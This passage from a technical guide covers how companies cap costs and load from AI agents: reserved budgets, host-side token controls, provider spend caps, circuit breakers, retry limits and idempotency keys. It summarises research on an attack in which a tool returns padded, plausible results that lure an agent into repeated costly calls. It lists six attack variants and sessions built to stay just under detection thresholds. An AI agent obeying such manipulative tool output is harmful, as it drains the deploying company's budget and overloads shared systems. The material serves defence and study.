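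The host resends the history at every turn, so later turns cost more than earlier ones. At $3 per million input tokens, and ignoring output costs, a $1 budget in the constructed example allows 22 turns and a $2 budget allows only 33. A model budget does much less to limit the load on connected systems. Those 22 turns can still cause up to 2,970 database attempts, so the host also needs a step limit.

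### Stopping before the next call

A budget stops spending only if a program compares the total with the cap before each model call and can refuse the call. A log records a call's cost afterwards, and a monthly bill may arrive after thousands of calls. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* describes five maturity levels for controlling agent costs and places companies that discover overruns through monthly bills at the lowest. The host is the best place to check the budget because it assembles the input and tracks which request each call belongs to.

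Even daily billing data arrives too late to catch an agent stuck in a loop. AWS updates the data in its budgeting service up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. A group of agents that spends $1 a minute can spend $720 in a 12-hour gap between updates.

When spending reaches a set threshold, an alert notifies someone but lets the agents keep running, while a hard cap blocks further calls. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both for its API and suggests setting alerts below the cap, which gives someone time to investigate before the cap interrupts legitimate work. An alert alone is weak protection at night, when nobody may read it for hours.

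Companies should check whether their limits are hard or only send notifications, because a provider can change this. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had said project limits now only sent notifications and the documentation was wrong. OpenAI restored hard limits on 22 July 2026, according to *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026).

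A budget also fails to cap consumption if only the model can act on it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model how many tokens it has left so that it can finish in an orderly way. Anthropic calls this budget advisory, and the model may exceed it. The budget also counts each token only once, even if the host resends it many times. In the 40-turn run from the constructed example, the tool results would count as 39,000 tokens, while the provider would process 940,000 input tokens. The feature may prevent abrupt endings in runs without malicious input, but text that convinces a model its task is unfinished could also lead it to ignore the budget.

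### Reserving the money first

Suppose 13 agents share a budget with $5 left, and each is about to make a call that costs $0.50. The host checks the balance for each agent before any of the calls is charged, finds $5 each time, and starts the call. Together the calls cost $6.50, $1.50 over the budget, although every check was correct when the host made it.

The host can prevent this by reserving the money before each call:

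1. It calculates the most that the call can cost, from the length of the input and the cap on the output.
2. In a single operation, it checks that this amount is available and deducts it from the budget.
3. If too little remains, it refuses the call.
4. After the call, it replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget.

In the example, the first ten calls reserve the whole $5, and the host refuses the other three.

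*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets and proposes software that works this way. The host can only estimate how many tokens the provider will count, so the software multiplies the estimate by a safety margin. After a successful call, it returns the unused part of the reservation to the budget. After a failed call, it deducts the whole reservation, because the provider may still charge for the failure.

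*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, treats failures more precisely. The system releases the reservation if it can confirm that a call never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. It also has a preliminary check that rejects any operation too large for the budget. All 13 agents in the example would pass this check because it sets no money aside.

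Without a reservation, the final call can push spending over the cap. Avilla (2026) demonstrates this in *Budgets* using Anthropic's service for running agents, which checks spending between model requests and lets the request that crosses the cap finish. A research agent with a cap of $0.10 spent $0.12. The service then paused the session and kept its files and history, so the agent could continue when Avilla raised the cap to $5. It finished the report for a total of $1.83.

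Reservations set aside money that most calls will not use. Suppose a call has 40,000 input tokens at $3 per million and may write up to 32,000 output tokens at $15 per million. Its maximum cost is $0.60, so a budget of $5 allows only eight such calls at once. If each call writes only 500 tokens, it costs about $0.13, and the same budget would have covered 39. A cap of 4,000 output tokens lowers the reservation to $0.18 and allows 27 calls at once. *Concordat* (2026) describes agent-coordination software that similarly caps each reply at the number of tokens left in the budget.

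The calculation also has to include everything the provider charges for, such as paid searches and the guardrail's own model calls, but Anthropic's session budget counts only the cost of model tokens. *Token Budgets* points out that any accounting on the customer's side relies on the provider to report usage correctly.

### Tool results that the company pays for repeatedly

Reservations keep a run within its budget, but an attacker can still use up that budget before the agent finishes its task. Zhang and colleagues studied how an attacker could do this through a tool the company has already approved.

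After a company connects a tool, it pays for each of the tool's results again at every later turn because the host resends the conversation history. A list of approved servers controls which ones the agent may call, but doesn't limit how often the company pays for the text they return.

The attacker in the study controls only that text. The tool keeps its name, description and address, the user makes an ordinary request, and the attacker has no access to the host or the model account. The results have the expected format and look relevant, but they contain padding and a reason to make another call. The researchers tested six versions of the attack:

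| Version | What the tool's results do | Average cost of a run | Runs above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Add a similar amount of padding every time | $1.43 | 14 of 16 |
| Varied | Change in format and length | $1.18 | 12 of 14 |
| Delayed | Start small and grow later | $0.53 | 17 of 19 |
| Several tools | Send the agent from one tool to another | $0.48 | 2 of 3 |
| Scheduled | Grow in planned steps and keep reporting that confirmation needs another page | $0.34 | 5 of 14 |
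| Long output | Lead the model to write long analyses | $0.29 | 1 of 3 |

The version with several tools also changed the tools' descriptions, so it needs more access than the others.

The main data set has 243 runs, with and without an attack, on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 120B and Qwen3 235B. Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The highest ratio of total input to first input was 14,293, from the constant version on Mistral Large. Normal runs on that model had a median ratio of 24.

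List prices were available for 69 attacked runs, of which 51 cost more than $0.10. The most expensive cost $3.40. None of the nine normal runs with list prices cost more than $0.025. This comparison includes few normal runs, and they used a different task, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the attack alone.

The crudest attack, constant padding, was not always the most effective. On Llama 3.3 70B, every run with constant padding ended within two turns, at an average ratio of 23, while the delayed version kept the agent going longer and reached 386. Results also varied greatly between runs. In 11 runs of the varied version on the same model, the median ratio was 1, so the agent typically stopped after its first call, but one run reached 2,437. A company that tested this attack only a few times could easily and wrongly conclude that the model was immune.

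### Keeping, dropping or compressing the history

The host could stop resending old results, but the agent may need them. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling earlier results, using 12 tasks with two kinds of result on two model services, Groq and Mistral. The host either kept every result or replaced each earlier one with a short marker of where it came from or a summary of the facts. An ordinary program wrote the summaries by fixed rules, so they needed no extra model call.

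| Treatment of earlier results | Extra cost of keeping everything, compared with this treatment | Tasks completed when the agent needed earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | – | At least 10 of 12 on each service |
| Drop | 22.3% on Groq, 35.9% on Mistral | 2 of 12 on each service |
| Compress | 21.2% on Groq, 30.0% on Mistral | 10 of 12 on one service, 11 of 12 on the other |

The cost figures come from tasks in which the latest result repeated the earlier facts, while the completion figures come from tasks in which each step supplied a new fact. Compression saved nearly as much as deletion and preserved most of the agent's ability to finish.

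The tasks had only three tool steps each, and keeping everything typically added about a hundredth of a cent. The saving should be larger in longer runs because the repeated input grows with the square of the number of turns. The tasks were also unusually easy to compress because they asked for things like a sum, a sorted list or a majority vote, where a program can identify which facts matter. A fixed rule is much more likely to discard something important from a customer's long complaint.

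### Four controls in the host

Compression shrinks old results but doesn't limit the number of later calls or the length of the model's replies. The researchers therefore added four controls that the host applies before it sends a result back to the model:

- **Input size** caps the input tokens in a turn and in a session.
- **Input growth** compares each turn's input with the previous one.
- **Repeated calls** caps consecutive turns with tool calls, calls per turn and total calls.
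- **Cumulative cost** adds up the list price of all input and output so far and refuses further calls once the total passes a threshold.

For input growth, let *g* be the increase in input tokens since the previous turn and *p* the size of the first input. The host stops the run if

***g* > A, or if *g* > 2,000 and *g* / *p* > R**

The first condition catches any large jump. The second catches a smaller jump in a run that began with a short input, and its minimum of 2,000 tokens prevents alarms over trivial amounts. The researchers used three sets of thresholds:

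| Control | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in tokens (A) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth relative to the first input (R) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total tool calls | 10 | 15 | 30 |
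| Cumulative cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

A company should check these experimental settings against its own runs before copying them. The normal ten-turn run in the constructed example would exceed the strict and moderate caps on consecutive tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against the controls, which stopped every one at all three settings. A replay is a limited test because the attacker cannot adapt to the controls. An attack counted as stopped when the host refused all calls after the one that triggered a control, so the company still paid for the calls up to that point.

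The control on input growth was responsible for most of the early stopping. When the researchers switched it off, the other controls stopped five of the six versions at turns 4 to 6 instead of turns 2 and 3. The amount spent before the stop was 4.2 to 14.7 times as high.

An attacker who knows the thresholds can avoid triggering this control. The researchers built a session whose input grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, one token short of the moderate threshold. The cap on input size stopped it at the third turn, after it had spent $0.103. They built seven such sessions, mostly to avoid the growth control, and the most expensive reached $0.105 before another control stopped it. That session relied on long output and slightly exceeded the $0.10 threshold because the cost control, unlike a reservation, acts only after a call has exceeded the threshold.

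In live tests with five versions of the attack, the controls stopped 23 of 25 sessions. A provider's limit on request size blocked the other two before the controls acted. In a separate test with an MCP connection, the controls stopped all ten attacked sessions and let all 20 normal four-step tasks finish.

Moderate growth control raised two false alarms in 1,050 normal runs, both in runs with a very short first input. The researchers wrote the 210 prompts themselves, used simulated tool results and ran each prompt on five combinations of provider and model. No run could last more than eight turns, so the low rate is weak evidence about longer tasks.

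A company that wants a simpler rule can start with a fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens. In the same tests, this ceiling also stopped the replayed attacks and raised no false alarms. However, it acted later than an adjusted growth rule (at turn 4.67 on average, compared with turn 2.33) and let more of the attack through (26.1%, compared with 5.1%).

### Long tasks and budgets that grow with progress

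The controls performed far worse on long legitimate tasks. The moderate cap of five consecutive turns with tool calls interrupted all 60 runs of workflows with 8 to 12 steps, always at the sixth turn. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a rule that enforces the cap only when the retained history is also growing too fast. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 runs, and the full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But they had used the same 60 runs to design the rule, so those runs are not an independent test of it.

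Once the depth limit no longer stopped runs, the $0.10 cost cap still stopped seven of the 60. The researchers therefore tried a budget that grows with verified progress. A run starts with $0.10, and the host raises the cap to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the run passes set milestones. The host checks the milestones itself, because an attacker could influence a progress report from the model or a tool. For the complaint-handling agent, the host might check the payment system for the refund instead of relying on the agent's claim that it had paid one.

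On 24 workflows with ten milestones each, the agent completed 22 with the growing budget and 13 with a fixed cap of $0.10. The fixed cap interrupted nine runs, each after nine of the ten milestones. But the growing budget allowed up to 60% more spending, so a fixed cap of $0.16 might have done just as well. The order of the runs could also have mattered, since eight of the nine interruptions occurred when the fixed-cap run went first and had less cached input. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the benefit of checking progress.

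The argument for the growing budget is that it limits a run that achieves nothing to $0.10, while a fixed cap lets every attack spend the full $0.16. The comparison included no attacks, so it does not show how much the growing budget would save.

### Why the host has to do it

Few tool servers have controls of this kind. Zhang and colleagues collected 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software and read the full code of 95 chosen at random. They could verify safeguards in only 17 (17.9%). Nine limited repeated calls, seven limited the rate of requests, five capped input size, and one limited cost. None had all four. The researchers could not see limits that companies set when they deploy the software, so the true share of protected servers may be higher.

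A tool server can't easily enforce a budget because it receives only the calls made to it and has no record of what the run has spent. The maintainers of MCP's Python software kit closed the researchers' report of the problem, replying that the host application is responsible for limiting how tool results return to the model. This is a reasonable division of work, but a company that writes its own host cannot assume that MCP supplies any of these controls.

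### Dividing a budget among agents

When an agent starts others, each needs a limit that comes out of the same total. *AGENTSUS01-BP01 Design specialized agents with explicit resource boundaries*, part of AWS's Agentic AI Lens design guidance, advises passing the remaining time, tokens and retries to every agent that another agent starts. Otherwise, AWS warns, the total cost of the workflow is unbounded, whatever limit the first agent has.

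In the constructed example, giving each of the 13 agents its own budget of $5 permits $65 in total. To keep the whole request within $5, the agents could divide the money like this:

| Level | Agents | Each keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Agents it starts | 3 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Agents they start | 9 | $0.20 | $1.80 |

The first agent gives $1 to each of the three agents it starts, and each of those passes on $0.60. When an agent finishes, its parent gets back whatever is left. The first agent keeps the most because it has to read the others' reports and write the final answer.

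Agents that run in parallel can all use the same ten minutes, so each should inherit the same deadline rather than a share of the time. Retries, like money, need to be divided among the agents, since three agents that each inherit an allowance of three retries can make nine.

In *Concordat*, the software subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's, so the two agents cannot spend the same money. It also does not allow a child an unlimited amount of anything that is limited for the parent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave a child minus $10 gained $10. It also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The next version fixed both errors, but anyone who writes such a system should test it with negative and zero amounts.

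*Agent libOS* keeps the money in a common pool and charges each use to the agent responsible and to every agent above it, so no money sits unused with an agent that doesn't need it. The first agent's cap limits spending across the whole tree of agents, but as with a shared turn counter, each agent also needs its own lower cap.

### Caps that providers and gateways enforce

A cap at the model provider still applies when a thief uses a stolen API key from another computer, whereas a budget in the host does not. A provider cap also helps if someone has misconfigured the host. Such caps became more common in mid-2026. Baker distinguishes caps on a single run, which Anthropic and AWS offer, from caps on a month's spending, which OpenAI and Google offer.

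Anthropic's session budget covers the main agent and all the agents it starts. An operator can set it only when creating the session and cannot restore it after removing it. AWS limits the iterations, time and tokens for each invocation in AgentCore, its service for running agents.

Monthly caps vary in how quickly they act. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for the Gemini API cap, and customers must pay for anything spent in the meantime. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a similar cap for several services. This cap uses estimated list prices because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. Google intends it to act within minutes for AI services, according to IT Brief UK.

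AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* explains how a company can build its own hard stop for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models. When a team's spending reaches its budget, a notification starts a small program that blocks the team's access to the models. The block can happen only after the billing data has caught up with the spending. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describe monthly caps for organisations and for workspaces, which are subdivisions of an organisation's account.

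| Monthly cap | What it covers | Delay or gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation or project | Not instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed the cap |
| Google, Gemini API | Project | About ten minutes |
| Google Cloud | One service in one project | Minutes for AI services, and requests in progress finish |
| Anthropic | Organisation or workspace | A cap on the default workspace can miss some usage, including managed agent sessions |
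| Mistral | Workspace | No cap unless an administrator sets one |
| Amazon Bedrock, with a stop built by the customer | Team | Typically 8–12 hours between updates of the budget data |

Agents can overspend a cap by as much as their rate of spending multiplied by the delay before the cap takes effect. Anthropic's lowest standard rate limits for Claude Opus 5.5 allow two million uncached input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, using the full limits costs $20 a minute. A ten-minute delay would add $200, and a 12-hour delay would add $14,400. The company should set the cap below the most it can afford to lose, by at least the amount it could spend during the delay.

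A gateway, a server that passes a company's model calls on to the provider, can act faster and apply limits to individual people. The gateway that Anthropic offers for its Claude apps checks each developer's daily, weekly or monthly cap before every request. It adds the cost only after the response, so simultaneous requests can all pass the check, as happened with the 13 agents that all saw $5. A developer with 50 agents running at once could exceed the cap by the cost of roughly 50 calls.

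If the gateway's database fails, the gateway lets requests through unless an administrator has chosen the option that blocks them. It also applies a group's cap to each member separately, so a cap of $100 a day on a group of 30 people permits $3,000 a day in total.

A runaway fleet of agents spending $20 a minute would reach the $500 monthly cap of Anthropic's lowest standard tier in 25 minutes. Every other program in the organisation would then lose access until the next month or until Anthropic raised the limit. Separate projects or workspaces with their own caps limit the damage. AWS also recommends setting budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day, and slowing an agent down before shutting it off, so that the monthly cap is seldom the first limit reached.

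If an administrator lifts a Google Cloud spending cap after it has been triggered, the cap will not trigger again that month unless someone raises its amount. Someone who lifts it at night to get customers back online may therefore leave spending uncapped without having fixed its cause.

The host also needs to distinguish spending-cap errors from rate-limit errors. When an organisation reaches the spending cap of its Anthropic tier, the API returns the same type of error as it does for requests sent too quickly, but with a different detailed code and no suggested waiting time. A host that handles both errors the same way will keep retrying, and every attempt will fail until access resumes.

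## Using circuit breakers and retry limits between services

A model's token budget does little to limit retries between the services behind a tool, because those retries use no tokens. The services have to limit retries themselves, or the retries can keep a database overloaded long after the original fault is gone.

### How a retry storm outlives its cause

Suppose a database can answer 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 800. It queues up to 5,000 requests and answers them in order. Each caller gives up after two seconds and makes up to three attempts.

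1. A short fault stops the database, and the queue fills.
2. The fault ends and the database runs at full speed again. But a request now spends five seconds in the queue, so its caller has given up before the answer is ready.
3. Every caller therefore makes all three attempts, and 2,400 requests per second arrive instead of 800.
4. The queue stays full, and the database spends its whole capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for.

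This continues until new requests fall below 333 per second, a third of the database's capacity. If each request caused 27 attempts, as in the constructed example, new requests would have to fall below 37 per second. But if the callers stopped retrying, 800 requests per second would arrive, the queue would shrink by 200 per second, and answers would be on time again after 15 seconds.

Bronson and colleagues called this kind of outage a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). It persists after its trigger is gone because a feedback loop sustains it, so repairing the original fault may not end the outage. They consider the loop the root cause, since many different triggers can lead to the same state. Brooker (2021), in a blog post about the paper, doesn't find this controversial.

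Metastable failures are rare but severe. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 such failures, though a few reports lacked the detail to confirm them. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Most outages with a known length lasted over four hours, and the longest lasted 73.5 hours. In over 55% of cases, engineers reduced load directly, for example by throttling or dropping requests.

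Huang and colleagues also explain why a system can be close to this state without looking overloaded. A database that handles 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. Companies run systems this way because it is efficient, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. An agent that sends many unusual queries that the cache cannot answer could have a similar effect.

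### The classic circuit breaker

Engineers usually trace the circuit breaker in software to Michael Nygard's 2007 book *Release It!*. It sits between a caller and a service and has three states, which Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes as follows:

1. **Closed.** Requests pass through, and the breaker counts recent failures. The count resets at intervals, so occasional errors don't add up. If failures pass a threshold within the set period, the breaker opens.
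2. **Open.** The breaker rejects every request immediately, without contacting the service, and starts a timer.
3. **Half-open.** When the timer ends, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes and resets the count. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

In the retry storm above, an open breaker in front of the database would stop new requests from arriving, and the database would clear its queue in five seconds. The half-open state would then keep the callers from all returning at once before anyone knows whether the database has recovered.

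A breaker's waiting time should match how long the service usually takes to recover. Microsoft's resilience library for .NET defaults to five seconds, which is enough for a brief overload but not for a database restart. A breaker can also start with a few seconds and wait longer each time a trial request fails. If a service's error message includes a retry time, the breaker can open immediately and stay open until then, even if there haven't been more failures.

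Timeouts affect how quickly a breaker reacts. If a service hangs and each caller waits 60 seconds before timing out, the breaker counts no failures for the first minute. Meanwhile, the waiting calls occupy threads and connections that other work may need.

The caller must also treat a rejection by the breaker differently from an ordinary error. Microsoft advises developers to write retry code that stops when the breaker indicates that the fault isn't temporary. Otherwise the layers above keep retrying while the breaker is open. The breaker protects the database from these retries, but they still reach the gateway in front of it.

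### Switching off only the retries

An open circuit breaker rejects first attempts as well as retries, including some requests that an overloaded service could have answered. Tavori and colleagues' RetryGuard system switches off only the retries.

Their model of a long overload shows why limiting retries causes few extra failures. Retries help with brief, random errors, but they can't add capacity. Suppose 1,500 requests per second arrive at a service that can answer 1,000. A third must fail, whatever the retry policy. If callers make up to three attempts, the service receives about 3,260 attempts per second instead of 1,500, with no more requests answered.

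RetryGuard measures the share of requests that each service rejects. If that share stays above a threshold for a set time, RetryGuard switches off retries to the service, then restores them once the share has stayed below the threshold for some time. In one deployment, it switched off retries when the share stayed above 20% for 30 seconds, and later restored them gradually. RetryGuard applies this rule separately at each service, so it doesn't need a central controller.

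In the first test system, AWS Lambda functions wrote to a DynamoDB database. Lambda adds capacity almost instantly, while DynamoDB adjusts more slowly. When the researchers raised traffic by 200% with the default retry settings, the database took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise. During that time, functions ran up to 2,000% longer than usual while they waited and retried, which added cost because AWS charges for running time. The database also scaled to about 20% more capacity than necessary because the retries counted as demand.

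The researchers then compared RetryGuard with three AWS retry policies:

| Retry policy | Retries per request | Requests rejected | Relative resource bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Legacy | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.29× |
| AWS Standard | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.29× |
| AWS Adaptive | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.67× |
| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.00× |

The policies differ greatly in cost, but about the same number of requests fail under each, as the model predicts. In a second system, a four-service application on Kubernetes, the peak number of running copies fell from 616 to 209 with RetryGuard. Rejections fell from 5% to 4%, and average response time fell from 5.17 to 4.02 seconds.

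Tavori and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits retries. The attacker sends a few seconds of heavy traffic and then stops. The rejected requests stay in the system as pending retries and compete with new requests, so the overload and the extra charges continue for minutes. By repeating the burst, the attacker can keep the bill high while sending little traffic. RetryGuard should cut off the retries within one measuring interval, but the results in the table come from a sustained rise in traffic rather than short bursts.

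With shorter measuring intervals, RetryGuard removed over 90% of unnecessary retries under light overload, but rejections under normal load rose from 1.0% to 5.3% because it sometimes switched off retries that would have succeeded.

### Waiting longer, and not all at once

When callers fail at the same time and wait equally long before retrying, their retries also arrive at the same time. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, encountered this while testing a gateway that moves conversations to a second model provider when the first one fails. In one test, 100 conversations switched at once to a free tier of Google's Gemini API that allowed 15 requests per minute. The provider accepted a handful and rejected the rest, which all waited exactly two seconds and tried again.

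One hundred callers that retry every two seconds can send 3,000 requests per minute, 200 times what the provider allowed. Pandey and Singh report that the synchronised waves kept the rate limit from recovering. Eventually the gateway ran out of network connections on its own machine and crashed.

They replaced the fixed wait with exponential backoff and jitter, which means that the wait roughly doubles after each failure and includes a random delay. For attempt number *a*, counted from zero, the wait in seconds was

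**min(30, 2ᵃ + a random number between 0 and 1)**

The crashes stopped, but the tests do not support Pandey and Singh's conclusion that this method is sufficient as well as necessary. The final 750 runs used a different fallback provider, so they do not show that the formula works with a limit of 15 requests per minute. At that rate, 100 requests take more than five minutes, but the gateway allowed only five attempts per request, which the formula spreads over about half a minute. Most conversations would probably still fail. They need a queue, a provider with more capacity or an accurate error message.

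The random part of this formula is also small, so callers that failed at the same moment retry within about a second of each other. Choosing the whole wait at random, between zero and the current maximum, spreads the retries more evenly.

Backoff does not reduce the maximum number of attempts, and in serverless systems long waits add to the bill because the function usually keeps running while it waits to retry. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, a companion catalogue of gateway failures, note that a provider may also charge for text it generated before a call failed, so every wave of retries can cost money without producing a usable answer. They recommend a circuit breaker at the gateway in addition to backoff.

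### Retrying in one layer only

With the shared limit of 40 turns, the constructed example still allows up to 5,400 database attempts, because each of the 200 backend requests can cause 27. If only one of the three layers retries, each backend request can cause at most three attempts, and the maximum falls to 600.

It also matters which layer retries:

| Layers that retry | Attempts on the gateway | Attempts on the customer system | Attempts on the database |
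|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Tool server only | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Customer system only | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The layer next to the failing service is usually the best place to retry, because a retry there doesn't repeat the work of the layers above. But the customer system can't retry a failure of the gateway, so that error goes back to the model, which can use one of its remaining turns to try again.

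The company has to check every client library to disable retries in the other layers, since many retry by default. AWS's libraries count the first request toward the maximum number of attempts, so the correct setting there is 1. Six hundred attempts is still 12 times the 50 in a normal run, but most of the remaining increase comes from the 40 turns, not retries.

Where a company can't change every layer, a retry budget can limit the damage by capping retries as a share of all requests, for example at one retry for every ten requests. If each of the three layers had a budget of 10%, the total load on the database would rise by at most a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). But the budget applies to the service's combined traffic, so a single agent's requests could still get all 27 attempts if other callers' requests succeed and leave the allowance unused. In simulations by Tavori and colleagues,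 reducing the budget from 0.25 to 0.1 lowered retries and delay, but some useless retries remained.

### Deadlines and separate capacity

Services often keep working on a request after the caller has timed out. Suppose the tool server times out after ten seconds, while the customer system allows six seconds for each of its three attempts to call the database. If the first two attempts time out, the third begins at 12 seconds, two seconds after the tool server stopped waiting.

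Passing a deadline down the chain prevents this. The tool server sends the time by which it needs an answer, and every service includes that time in its own requests. Before starting work or retrying, each service checks the deadline and stops if it has passed. The database should also discard expired requests from its queue. In the retry storm described earlier, the database would have skipped the abandoned requests and used its capacity for requests whose callers were still waiting.

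A breaker or a deadline applies to individual calls, but many acceptable calls together can still use up a shared resource. Separate capacity pools, called bulkheads, keep some of it for other users. For example, a customer system with 100 database connections might reserve 80 for staff and allow agents at most 20. A runaway agent can then delay other agents, but employees can still open customer records. However, connections in one pool may sit idle while requests wait in the other.

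Retries can also have a separate pool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that new requests and recovery traffic compete for the same service just when its capacity has fallen, and recommends admission limits, random delays and reserved capacity for recovery. Some agent frameworks include several of these controls. For example, *EffGen* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) lists circuit breakers, separate pools, retries with random delays and timeout propagation among its framework's features.

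### Requests that are safe to repeat

Circuit breakers and retry limits don't make a retry safe. If the payment system times out after the agent requests a refund, it may have failed before paying, in which case a retry is correct. But it may also have paid and been too slow to confirm, and then a retry pays the customer twice.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller attaches to an operation and reuses on every attempt. When the payment system receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If a service doesn't support these keys, the host can check whether the payment went through before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the outside system first substantially reduced duplicate actions while task success remained high. The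 check adds a request, so it also needs to count toward the limits.

The host should manage the key, because a model may not reuse it reliably. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an irrelevant one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two other models in the same family, Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times. The tasks were synthetic, but in a real system the same error could refund a customer twice.

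A key must also survive a crash. In the design Jarmak describes, the host records the intended action and its key before sending the request. If the host then fails, its replacement finds the record of the unfinished action and repeats the request with the same key. If it used a new key, the payment system would treat the repeated request as a new refund.

### When the model does the retrying

An ordinary retry counter applies to one request, but after an error an agent can try again in ways the counter doesn't track. If a search for "John Smith" fails, the model may search for "J. Smith", which the client library treats as a new request with a full set of attempts. The model may instead switch to a reporting tool that reads the same overloaded database.

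It is also hard to predict whether a model will retry a failed call. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested how open models respond to a temporary tool error that another attempt would probably fix. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Models can also persist too long. Woo and colleagues cite a benchmark with deliberate tool failures in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials.

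Retrying often doesn't help, because many tool failures don't go away by themselves. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* derived its mix of faults from problem reports in 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers, and 91.3% of that mix was permanent. People are more likely to report faults they can reproduce, so the permanent share in daily operation is probably lower. Failed attempts also stay in the conversation history, which raises the error rate of the next attempt in the mathematical model from *Why Retrying Fails* (2026).

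The host can respond better if it sorts errors before the model sees them. The first two columns below follow the categories that Woo and colleagues use, and the third applies them to a host:

| Type of error | Example | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Dropped connection, rate limit | Wait and repeat the call if that is safe |
| Correctable | A required value is empty | Let the model correct the call, up to a small limit |
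| Permanent for this run | Permission denied | Block the tool and have the model tell the user |
| Unclear | Missing file | Let the model decide, within the step limit |

Woo and colleagues found that how the host presents an error also matters. They kept the failed call in the history and added a message describing the error and saying what to do next. On one benchmark, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for larger ones. On another, it made no measurable difference. Such guidance can reduce wasted calls but isn't guaranteed to, so the host still has to refuse calls once a breaker is open.

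That breaker should count failures by downstream service, across all tools and wordings. In the example, errors from the search tool and the reporting tool would count together because both depend on the customer database. Once the breaker opens, the host can remove both tools from the list it sends to the model, so the model doesn't spend turns on calls the host would reject.

Some agent frameworks add their own retries between the model and the tool. One Google plugin, for instance, retries a failed tool call up to three times and gives the model advice. These retries add another layer to the worst-case calculation, and a company that wants retries in only one place has to switch them off.

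### Breakers for calls that succeed

A circuit breaker that counts errors will not stop most of the deliberate attacks described earlier, because every call in them can succeed. The status tool that led an agent to make 200 calls returned a valid, accurate answer each time, so the error rate was zero and the breaker would have stayed closed. The tool server that withheld its result also returned well-formed replies.

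An error count can also miss faults. In the fault mix from public MCP servers, 19.1% of cases were wrong or malformed results that were returned like normal ones. Pandey and Singh describe gateway failures that corrupt a conversation while every request returns the standard success code.

The breaker therefore needs a second trigger based on volume or cost. Suppose agents normally send the customer database up to 400 requests in a busy minute, and a normal run sends 50 in total. The company might set one breaker to open at 1,200 requests per minute from all agents and another to stop any run that sends more than 150. The first protects the database from many agents at once, while the second catches a single runaway agent whose requests would not stand out in the total. A breaker can limit spending per minute in the same way.

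A volume breaker should end or suspend the run that caused the excess, and a person should look at the calls before a suspended run continues. The breaker can't use the classic half-open test, because a single status request let through after a pause would succeed, closing the breaker and restarting the loop. If the excess came from many runs, the breaker can restore traffic in steps and check that the volume stays normal.

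Thresholds that adjust automatically are risky here. Microsoft describes breakers that use machine learning to adapt to traffic patterns, which can help with natural failures, but a gradual attack can defeat them, just as it can defeat an adaptive firewall limit. A fixed threshold that people review when legitimate use grows avoids this problem. A slow attack can still stay below any rate threshold, so the step limit and the budget have to cap the total.

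### Preventing attackers from using the breaker

A circuit breaker that protects a service can also cut people off from it. Suppose a database's breaker opens when more than half of the calls in a minute fail. In one minute, employees' agents make 400 successful calls, and an attacker causes one agent to make 600 calls that fail. The error rate is 60%, so the breaker opens and everyone loses access, even though the database was working.

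Giving each user a separate breaker makes it much harder for an attacker to open the shared one. If each user's breaker opens after 20 failures, the attacker's agent contributes only 20 failed calls. The overall error rate is then 20 out of 420, under 5%, and the shared breaker stays closed. An attacker with many accounts could still reach the shared threshold, but would need 20 failures from each of more than 20 accounts.

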